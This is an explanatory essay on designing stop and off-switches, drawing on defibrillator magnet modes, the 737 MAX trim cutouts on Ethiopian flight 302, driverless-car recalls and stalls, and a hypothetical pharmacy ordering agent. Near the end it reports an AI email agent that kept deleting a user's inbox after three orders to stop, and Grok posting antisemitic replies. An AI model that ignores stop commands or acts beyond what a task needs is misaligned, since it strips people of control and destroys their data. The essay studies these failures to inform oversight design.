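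Turning the magnet response off was a reasonable precaution while Guidant investigated, though nobody in June 2005 had the numbers needed to tell whether the advice was right. Four cases in 46,000 is about one in 11,500, while mistaken shocks affect at least one ICD patient in fifty. On those figures alone, far more patients would benefit from a working magnet response than would be harmed by a stuck switch. But missing a needed shock can be fatal, which is worse than the pain a mistaken shock usually causes, and Guidant couldn't yet tell whether hundreds more cases would follow. By August the company had announced on-screen warnings for its programmers and regulators had approved a new switch, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall CONTAK RENEWAL 4 and CONTAK RENEWAL 4 HE*.

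Five years later the company gave the opposite advice about a more common fault. Boston Scientific's *COMMUNICATION URGENTE DE SECURITÉ PRODUIT*, a letter to French doctors, concerned ICDs built between January 2006 and November 2007, in which applying a magnet could itself jam the switch closed. This had happened in one device in 670 over an average of 38 months, about 17 times the rate in Guidant's first notice. Boston Scientific still told doctors to leave the magnet response on unless they had confirmed a stuck switch. It judged that being able to stop shocks in an emergency mattered more than the protection gained by turning the response off.

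The company put the chance of harm to a patient at less than one in a million over five years, provided that doctors found and reprogrammed stuck devices quickly. This is far lower than the fault rate of one device in 670 because harm also requires a dangerous rhythm to start before anyone notices the fault. As an illustration, using figures that are not the company's, suppose a patient has a one in 20 chance of needing treatment in any given year, and the ICD's beeping brings the patient to hospital within two days. The chance of needing treatment in those two days is about one in 3,650. Multiplied by one in 670, this gives about one in 2.4 million. If the device were silent and the fault went unnoticed for three months, the same calculation would give about one in 54,000, so much of the safety depends on the beep.

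Doctors could leave most of the devices with stuck switches in place by turning off the magnet response, which also stopped the beeping. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall Guidant, CONTAK RENEWAL 3/3RF*, the American record of the recall, describes another way to find a stuck switch. An ICD stops taking its daily measurements while its switch is closed, so a gap in the data it sends to the clinic may reveal the fault. But the monitoring system raised no alert for missing measurements, so someone had to look for the gap.

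Newer sensors have largely removed this problem. Censi, Mattei and colleagues (2022) note in *iPhone 12 MagSafe technology and cardiac implantable devices* that reed switches have always had a small chance of staying closed after the magnet is removed, and that Hall sensors do not have this fault.

### Phones, clothing and mistaken identity

Even a working sensor can't distinguish a nurse's magnet from any other. The iPhone 12, released in 2020, contains magnets that line it up with a wireless charger. Censi and colleagues used one to trigger magnet mode in all 12 implantable devices they tested, six pacemakers and six ICDs, at distances of up to a centimetre. The field at the phone's surface was about 50 gauss, five times the level that must not affect implanted devices.

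The researchers needed several attempts, however, to find a position where the phone affected the implant, and moving the phone by a few millimetres usually restored normal operation. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* describes a separate test in which an iPhone 12 held over the implant affected 18.3% of 164 patients. On average, the phone had to be within about a millimetre of the skin. The FDA judged the risk low in 2021, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *FDA Warning Magnets in Consumer Electronics May Affect Medical Devices* (2021). Apple advises keeping its products more than six inches from an implant, or twelve inches while they are charging wirelessly.

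A magnet in clothing is more worrying because it can stay over an ICD for hours. Wong, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *An unusual case of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator inhibition*, describe a 34-year-old woman whose ICD kept sounding an alarm, mostly at night. The alarm stopped whenever she had a bath or shower. Her doctors found nothing wrong with the device and eventually traced the problem to a new maternity bra. Its magnetic clip, about a centimetre wide, sat directly over her ICD and had a field of up to 800 gauss. The alarms ended when she stopped wearing the bra.

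Another patient carried an e-cigarette in his shirt pocket without knowing that it contained a magnet. The magnet suspended his ICD's detection of dangerous rhythms four times before he told his doctors, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *e cigarettes magnetic component interferes with ICD function*. Devices implanted in the abdomen, as they sometimes are in children, are exposed to different objects. *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* reports a Japanese survey of 2,411 such devices that found 31 unintended magnet responses, 11 of them at school. Children often use tablets close to the stomach at school.

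The smartphone review cites an estimate that everyday magnets suspend ICD therapy at a rate of 6.9% per patient-year, or roughly seven events a year among 100 patients. Most are probably brief, and an event matters only if a dangerous rhythm starts during it. In early 2022 the reviewers knew of no documented harm from a phone or its accessories. But the lack of documented harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because some ICDs stop recording fast rhythms while in magnet mode. If a patient died with a phone over the device, its memory might show nothing unusual. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices* adds that a magnet can damage data already stored in the device.

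In most ICDs, therapy returns once the magnet is removed, but some older Guidant models had a setting called Change Tachy Mode With Magnet. Kilvington (2000), in *Magnet Management of AICD Modified*, a letter from a Guidant consultant to anaesthetists, explains that with this setting on, holding a magnet over the device for 30 seconds switched its treatment of fast rhythms on or off, and the change remained after the magnet was removed. To reverse it, someone had to take the magnet away for at least two seconds, then hold it over the device for another 30.

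The setting let doctors turn off an ICD without a programmer or tape. But if the person holding the magnet lost count, a brief test could become a lasting shutdown. The device's tones indicated whether therapy was on or off, but only to people who knew what they meant.

*Unintentional deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in health care settings* (2002) describes four patients whose ICDs' detection of fast rhythms was accidentally altered after health workers deliberately applied magnetic fields. The paper attributes this to features unique to one manufacturer's ICDs, probably Guidant's, and to staff not realising what kind of device the patient had. Three of the patients had ICDs in the chest, which staff may have mistaken for pacemakers. A magnet on a pacemaker would have started fixed-rate pacing, which would normally have stopped when the magnet was removed. The paper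 recommends having a specialist check the ICD as soon as possible after the magnet comes off.

### A switch without a password

A phone or a bra clip can suspend an ICD because the magnet response doesn't depend on who or what triggers it. This also makes the response useful, because an ambulance crew can stop mistaken shocks in a stranger without first finding out which hospital implanted the device. Morriston Hospital in Wales routinely gave magnets to its ICD patients, as Thomas, Barry and colleagues describe in *Routine Issuance of Clinical Magnets to Patients Receiving Implantable Defibrillators*.

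Security researchers generally want implanted devices to check who is giving them instructions. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?*, a 2021 paper, lists nine security requirements, including availability (authorised users can always reach the device), mutual authentication (the device and the equipment communicating with it each prove their identity) and authorisation (each user may do only certain things). Availability conflicts with the other two in an emergency, because a paramedic has a good reason to use the device but usually has no way to prove it.

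Most of the proposed schemes rely on a secret that the device and the programmer share in advance. *Security Mechanism Based on Hospital Authentication Server* (2014) describes one in which each implant has its own key, calculated from its serial number and a master key. Any programmer with the master key can calculate the key for any patient's implant, including that of a patient who falls ill far from home. But the master key must stay secret in every programmer that holds it, and the scheme doesn't help a paramedic who has only a magnet.

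There is a good case for restricting access to the programmer but not to the magnet. A programmer can turn off pacing and make lasting changes, while on most ICDs a magnet can only suspend antitachycardia therapy, and only while it stays in place. The magnet also has to be within a few centimetres of the device, so a conscious patient will usually notice someone using it. The main weakness of this argument is that the need for closeness doesn't protect against magnetic objects the patient is wearing, or against anyone near a patient who is asleep or confused.

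A password would have kept the bra clip and the e-cigarette from triggering the switch. It wouldn't have helped the four patients in the 2002 report, because the health workers who applied the magnets were authorized to use them and would presumably have had the password. They misunderstood what the magnets would do. Montgomery County's rules for ambulance crews address this kind of misuse by specifying when a crew may use the magnet. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice between obeying any request to stop and obeying only requests with a valid digital signature.

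### Tones, time limits and defaults

Patients have discovered unintended magnets mainly through the same tones that confirm a magnet's placement. The woman with the bra, the man with the e-cigarette and the four patients with stuck Guidant switches all had devices that made a sound. Patients with silent devices may have had similar episodes that nobody noticed, so the published cases probably understate the problem.

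A tone is most useful if, like Boston Scientific's, it lasts as long as the suspension. But when a device that can sound a tone stays silent, doctors may not know why. Kilvington wrote her letter after an anaesthetist placed a magnet over a Guidant ICD and heard nothing. The magnet might have been in the wrong place, or someone might have programmed the device to ignore it, and the only way to find out was to check the ICD with a device programmer.

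Biotronik's eight-hour limit is a nuisance for someone caring for a dying patient, but it would protect a patient who went home with a forgotten magnet taped to the chest. A similar limit might have made Guidant's stuck switches much less dangerous, because therapy would have returned after eight hours even with the switch closed. It would have helped the woman with the magnetic bra less, because she could have slept through most of a night before the limit took effect. A warning sound shortly before the limit expired would give carers time to act, but Biotronik's ICDs make no sound under a magnet.

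The default setting matters most when a device fails and nobody is there to choose. Crossley describes Safety Core, a backup mode in some Boston Scientific ICDs. It takes over after a major hardware failure, which is rare, and provides simple pacing and shocks. If a doctor had turned antitachycardia therapy off, Safety Core turns it back on. This is safer for most patients, because an unwanted shock is less serious than an untreated cardiac arrest, but it is the wrong choice for a dying patient who has asked for no more shocks.

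The pharmacy would have to make the same decision about a program that blocks its agent's orders. If the program crashed, the harness could let every order through or refuse them all. Refusing them is probably safer overnight, when most orders can wait until the pharmacist arrives, but a hospital about to run out of insulin might need them to go through.

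## The Boeing 737 MAX trim switches: automation that could not be cut off alone

The pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX can stop its software from moving the tail by flipping switches between their seats. The same switches cut power to the electric motor that the pilots normally use to adjust the tail. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew used the switches to stop a malfunctioning automatic system. They struggled to fly without the motor and apparently turned the power back on, which also brought back the automatic system. All 157 people on board died.

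### The tail, the thumb switches and the hand wheel

A 737 has a small horizontal wing on each side of its tail. The hinged rear edges, called elevators, move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column, and pulling back raises the nose. The rest, called the horizontal stabilizer, can also tilt, but more slowly. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer until they can fly steadily without pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer tilts too far nose-down, the pilots have to pull to hold the nose up, and eventually even a full pull isn't enough.

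A single electric motor tilts the stabilizer by turning a long screw. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on their control wheels, and the autopilot and other software can run it too. Without the motor, pilots can move the stabilizer through cables by turning a hand wheel between the seats. This is slow, because it takes about 15 turns to move the stabilizer by one degree, or one unit on the cockpit scale, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17.

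The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor on the aircraft's side indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it higher. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

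Pilots could interrupt MCAS by pressing a thumb switch, but five seconds after they let go, it would act again if the sensor still indicated a high angle. Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one because it assumed pilots would fully correct the trim each time. An expert panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later tested repeated activations in a simulator. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that the pilots needed considerable attention and repeated presses of the thumb switch to keep control.

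### What Boeing changed about the switches

Every 737 has two cutout switches for the stabilizer motor. On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, the right switch ("Auto Pilot") could cut off the automatic commands while leaving the thumb switches working. The left switch ("Main Elect") could disable the thumb switches.

On the MAX, Boeing relabelled the switches "PRI" and "B/U", for primary and backup, and either one now cut all power to the motor. Baker and Gates (2019) compared the flight manuals for a Seattle Times investigation, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, and found that pilots could no longer turn off only the automation. The FAA's list of differences between the two models mentioned only the new labels.

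In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA then ordered airlines to have pilots handle such a fault with the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, which includes flipping both cutout switches. Ethiopian Airlines had added the instruction to its manuals four months before flight 302.

### Flight 302

The flight left Addis Ababa for Nairobi at 8:38 a.m. About ten seconds after takeoff, the reading from the left sensor, which MCAS was using, jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the control columns for most of the flight and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's.

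MCAS first acted at 8:40, once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. It moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with about 90 pounds of force and pressed his thumb switch for about two seconds, which made little difference. Five seconds after he let go, MCAS acted again and took the stabilizer down to 0.4, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). This time the captain held the thumb switch for nine seconds, which cut MCAS short and brought the stabilizer back up to 2.3.

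The first officer, who was 25 and had 361 hours of flying experience, twice suggested using the cutout switches. The captain agreed, and the crew used them. About five seconds later, MCAS sent a third nose-down command, but the switches kept the stabilizer from moving.

But the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, half its setting before MCAS first acted, and the pilots could no longer use the motor to correct it. For the next two and a half minutes they held the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds, at times pulling together. The engines stayed near takeoff power, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots.

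About a minute after the cutoff, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the hand wheel's handle folding out. Five seconds later, the first officer said the manual trim wasn't working either.

At 8:43 the captain told the first officer they weren't getting the nose up enough, then said "Put them up". The recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches going back on. The flight data confirms that the power had returned. The aircraft records presses of the thumb switches only when both cutout switches are on, and it now recorded two brief presses, which moved the stabilizer from 2.1 units to 2.3. About five seconds after the second press, MCAS acted for the fourth time and drove the stabilizer down to 1.0. The aircraft dived, and the recordings stopped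 23 seconds after this activation began.

The hand wheel most likely failed because it was too hard to turn, though the recordings don't show the reason. Air pushes harder on the stabilizer at high speed, and pulling back on the column adds to the load the wheel has to overcome. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* describes simulator runs suggesting that the aircraft may have been too fast and too far out of trim for the wheel alone. FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* reports tests in which pilots in some situations struggled to trim by hand or couldn't do it at all. Even a wheel that turned freely would probably have moved the stabilizer by less than one unit in the five seconds the attempt lasted.

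### Would the old switch have saved them?

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that if Boeing had kept the NG's switches, it could have instructed pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the "Auto Pilot" switch. That would have stopped MCAS while letting the crew keep trimming with their thumbs. "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine," he said. Lemme had left Boeing 22 years earlier and did not work on the MAX, according to The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations*, so he had no inside knowledge of why the company changed the switches.

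The flight data supports much of his argument. The captain's nine-second press had raised the stabilizer by 1.9 units. At that rate, he would have needed about 11 more seconds to return it to 4.6, where it had been before MCAS first acted. By hand, the same correction would have taken about 35 turns of a wheel that the first officer apparently couldn't move. The two brief presses near the end also show that the motor could still move the stabilizer nose-up at high speed.

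The data doesn't support Lemme's certainty, though. Before the cutoff, the crew had working thumb switches but stopped trimming at 2.3 units, well short of a full correction. The switches worked again for about the last half-minute of the flight, but the crew pressed them only briefly. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that they never countered all of the nose-down trim. Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the pilots bear. The final Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French and American investigators sharply criticised it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Still, the captain kept asking for more nose-up trim, and with MCAS off he would have had minutes instead of seconds to apply it. The old switch would probably have given the crew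 a much better chance if someone had told them to use it alone.

Boeing's procedure, however, was to use both switches. The company replied to Lemme that pilots had always flipped both in response to a runaway stabilizer, on the NG as well as the MAX, and that the new wiring matched the procedure. Two experienced 737 pilots told Baker and Gates that they knew of no procedure that used only one. So a crew on an NG-style aircraft who followed the checklist would have lost their thumb switches too.

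Boeing's reply explains why the change seemed harmless, but it doesn't show that the procedure suited an MCAS fault. Cutting all power makes sense if the motor is running out of control, which seems to be the fault the procedure was written for. On flight 302 the motor worked, but MCAS sent it the wrong commands. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing knew about this kind of fault and could have written a procedure for it, but the procedure would have needed a switch that Boeing had already removed.

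Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, made a different case for the simpler design. He argued that pilots pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are in no state to diagnose a fault and "need some gut-level instinctive things to do". The recorded forces on flight 302 fall in that range. The crew also faced a shaking column, two sets of disagreeing instruments and several audible warnings. Having to choose between two similar switches with different effects would have given them another chance to make a mistake. On an NG, a pilot who flipped only the left switch could have disabled the thumb switches and left the automation running.

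Moss's argument is a good reason to give pilots one simple action, but that action doesn't have to cut off everything. Earlier 737s had a control that was instinctive and selective. When a pilot pulled the column back, a switch inside it blocked any command to trim the nose down but left nose-up trim available. When the plane's nose drops, a frightened pilot will pull back without thinking. Boeing had to disable this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was designed to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling. This removed the stop that pilots were most likely to use.

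### What regulators changed

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. It left the cutout switches unchanged and limited MCAS instead. The FAA (2020) required the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle. MCAS must also never move the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't control the nose with the elevators. A new monitor compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts down faulty stabilizer commands. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete new training, including a session in a full flight simulator.

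The expert panel considered bringing back separate switches but concluded that they "would serve no purpose with the current checklist procedures" and warned that a pilot who improvised with them could make matters worse. The first point is rather circular, since no checklist for the MAX could include a switch that the MAX doesn't have. The second is more persuasive. The new software also makes the question less urgent, because it turns off MCAS and a related trim function by itself if the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensors on flight 302 differed by as much as 59 degrees. In effect, the MAX now has an automatic, selective off-switch for MCAS, so the pilots keep their electric trim and don't have to recognise the fault or choose a switch.

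Pilots may still have to cut all power to the motor for other faults, so they may still need the hand wheel. Boeing's own figures showed that turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force in normal flight. US rules set no numerical limit and require only that flying the aircraft not demand exceptional strength. The panel eventually accepted a Boeing report that the wheel met this standard. It also had Boeing add a warning to the runaway stabilizer checklist that the wheel may be hard to turn and may need both pilots. The checklist for a stabilizer motor that had stopped working already included this warning.

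### A usable fallback and an easy choice

A magnet leaves an ICD's pacing running, but the MAX's cutout switches left the pilots with a hand wheel that was little use at the speed they were flying. The crew of flight 302 could stop MCAS completely, but they couldn't safely leave it off. When the functions that remain after a stop are inadequate, the people who depend on them will be tempted to turn everything back on, which can undo the stop.

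The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose the pharmacist cancels the ordering agent's account with the supplier and tells staff to phone in urgent orders. If nobody answers the supplier's phone at night, a nurse who is running out of insulin will want the account restored, and restoring it would bring back the wrong orders along with the right ones. The pharmacy should test the phone line at night, before anyone has to rely on it. It may also help to place the night's essential orders before cancelling the account, just as pilots, according to Boeing's checklist, could use the electric trim to relieve the load on the stabilizer before turning the motor off.

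The right switch also has to be easy to choose for someone who is frightened, busy or new to the job. A night worker can easily tell a button for "orders" from one for "everything". Buttons named after the software they disable are much harder to choose between, and a worker who isn't sure which one to press may reasonably press both.

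## Driverless cars: removing one behaviour, and stops that did harm

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to keep them from rolling slowly through stop signs. A software update disabled that one behaviour and left the rest of the driving system on. This was easy because Tesla's engineers had written the rolling stop as a separate feature. Newer driving systems learn their behaviour from examples, so engineers may have no such feature to switch off. Halting the whole car is always possible, but a driverless car that halts in the wrong place can trap its passengers or block an ambulance.

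### The rolling stop

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In October 2020 the company added a "rolling stop" to the test version, FSD Beta. This feature let a car travel at up to 5.6 miles an hour through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop.

The car did this only when seven conditions were met, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The function had to be on in the car's FSD settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, at less than 5.6 miles an hour, with good visibility. It had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. If any condition failed,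 the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met with the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided on the recall. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Owners only had to install the update, which Tesla sent over the air.

In effect, the feature made the car roll if all seven conditions held and stop otherwise. If the first condition is always false, the car never rolls, and nothing else about its driving has to change. The engineers didn't need to teach the car anything new, since it already stopped fully whenever a pedestrian was near. Removing the feature meant a moment's delay at quiet junctions.

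Removing the feature didn't guarantee complete stops, though. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) lists "not coming to a complete stop" among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections. A car can also fail to stop for reasons that removing the feature doesn't fix, such as not recognising the sign.

### A behaviour that nobody wrote

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD. Musk said that version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had almost none of it (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Engineers call this kind of system end-to-end, because one trained network turns camera images directly into driving. Tesla trained the network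 to imitate human drivers, using video from its customers' cars.

Only 0.5% of people stop completely at stop signs, according to Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team. A network that imitates them will tend to learn the rolling stop that Tesla had removed the year before, and this time there is no setting to turn off. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, but during the drive the car still slowed at one stop sign and rolled over the painted line.

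The usual way to train out such a behaviour is to add examples of drivers who stop fully, or to make those examples count for more in training. But as in the pharmacy agent's model, different abilities share the same weights. A car that has learned to stop fully at stop signs might also start stopping where it should only give way, so engineers have to retest much more than stop signs.

One drive in an unreleased version is weak evidence of how well Tesla's training eventually worked. Later evidence is mixed. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an investigation, opened in October 2025, into cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the company's request for exemptions from European rules, reports that FSD passed 99.2% of its intersection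 tests in six European cities. It also reports fewer collisions than in Teslas that people drove themselves, although the comparison doesn't control for traffic or weather. A learned system may well be safer overall and still harder to correct in one respect.

In the same dossier, Tesla calls its approach incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations", which overstates the difficulty for some rules. Engineers can cap the car's speed at a fixed limit, whatever the network outputs, by putting an ordinary program between the network and the wheels. A rule about stop signs is harder to enforce this way, because the program would need its own way to recognise the sign and the place to stop.

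### Taking away the freeway

Regulators can also restrict where the cars drive without changing the software. In the first half of 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, suspended freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars. Its cars had entered closed construction zones in 13 incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closed work zone, near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

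California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, while rides on ordinary streets continued. The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

The restriction resembles cancelling the pharmacy agent's account with its supplier. It keeps driverless Waymos out of freeway work zones without requiring anyone to find the fault in the software. But passengers lose all freeway trips, even those that pass no roadworks, and the cars may still meet roadworks on ordinary streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes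 before they can return to freeways. That requirement seems reasonable because the earlier fixes failed.

### The Cruise collision

A driverless car that can't continue its trip needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's standard J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This is one kind of safe state, the broader term for a condition in which a stopped or restricted system does no further harm. A car parked at the kerb is usually in a safe state, but one stopped just past a blind bend is not.

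On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi steered to the right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped.

The car should have stayed where it was. Cruise had designed its software to choose a response after each collision, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The response was often to pull over out of traffic. In this case, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, Autoblog (2023) reports.

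Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA (2023) warns in its recall summary that moving after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash. But a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor scrape may be hit from behind.

The update still depends on the software recognising what the car has hit. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped after any collision until a person had looked through its cameras. That might have spared the pedestrian the second injury, but it requires enough people to be available to check.

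### A fleet waiting for answers

Waymo ran short of people to answer its cars' requests on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and waiting cars added to the congestion.

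The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, counts more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the company's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the SFCTA may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

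An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends one request for every 20 minutes it spends driving, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At first, 50 requests arrive each minute, so a queue forms and grows until 200 cars are waiting. The 800 still driving then send only 40 requests a minute, and each waiting car waits about five minutes. If the staff can answer only half as many requests, 20 a minute, the queue grows to 600 cars and each wait lasts half an hour, six times as long.

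The number of staff therefore matters a great deal, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. It set up the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and they worked in smaller outages. A brief stop at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars doing this at once can block the city's emergency services.

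During the blackout, Waymo eventually suspended service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Cruise, by contrast, had changed its software to keep a car still after a collision like the one in October.

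### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the cars' emergency buttons failed, the customer hotlines were busy, and the stalled cars led to several rear-end collisions.

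ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities thought the fault had probably triggered a "minimal risk" check, but the police were still investigating the cause. If the authorities were right, the cars may have stopped as their designers intended, but in places where stopping was dangerous. The passengers also lost their means of calling for help when they needed it. A stopped taxi should still be able to connect its passengers to a person, unlock its doors and flash its hazard lights.

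A car also needs enough energy to reach a good stopping place. Over the July 4 holiday in 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This rule was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle-approval laws.

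The wording is better than a requirement for a stop button alone, because a system that halts in a dangerous state doesn't meet it. It is less helpful for a system that has no safe way to halt, such as a device pacing a patient who depends on it. For those systems, the power to intervene matters more, since it allows a selective off-switch.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires less. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), anyone who puts a critical AI system in control of critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. No section of the act requires a way to shut the system down or return the facility to human control, although the words "requiring shutdown capabilities" appear in a title on the last page of the Montana Legislature's *Right to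 Compute Act* (2025). The operator also doesn't need the policy before switching the system on, because the law requires it "after deploying the system".

### Choosing what continues

No single baseline function would have suited all of these cars. A car with a pedestrian underneath should hold its brakes and call for help. A car at a dark junction should at least clear the crossing before it parks, and one on an elevated road should drive slowly to the next exit if it can. Each choice also depends on what still works, since a car that has lost its cameras may have to stop wherever it is.

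An AI agent can also be stopped halfway through a task. Suppose the pharmacy's agent is changing insulin suppliers and has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one. If the pharmacist stops it then, no insulin will arrive. Letting it place the new order first would be safer, unless the pharmacist is stopping it because it orders the wrong drugs. The harness could handle both cases by recording unfinished changes and, after a stop, either restoring the old order or alerting someone who can place a new one by hand.

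## Grok and an email agent: cutting outputs and permissions from outside the model

In July 2025 the AI company xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from posting text on the social network X but let it keep posting images for a while. This block on one kind of output worked. In February 2026 an AI agent began emptying the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. She typed three orders to stop, but the agent continued until she ended it at the computer. Her orders failed because the harness, the program around the model, didn't treat them as commands. She could have prevented the deletions by giving the agent read-only access to that inbox, which was all the task required.

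### Grok's public replies

Grok answers people who mention its account on X. On July 4, 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, announced that an update had "significantly" improved Grok. By July 8 it was praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting stereotypes about Jews, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

That afternoon Grok's public replies changed from text to images, a restriction that Information Age (2025) attributes to xAI. Later the images stopped too. People could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

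Blocking all public text spared xAI from deciding which replies were hateful, which is hard to automate. One of the worst replies used no slur, only a woman's surname followed by "every damn time". *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI also announced it had begun to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. Such a filter has to catch the remark about the surname without blocking an honest answer about the history of antisemitism.

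The simpler method caused high collateral loss because it blocked every useful public answer along with the hateful ones. It also didn't remove replies already on the site, which staff had to delete separately. xAI doesn't seem to have explained why it stopped the images as well, but one possible reason is that an image can contain words.

### The cause xAI gave

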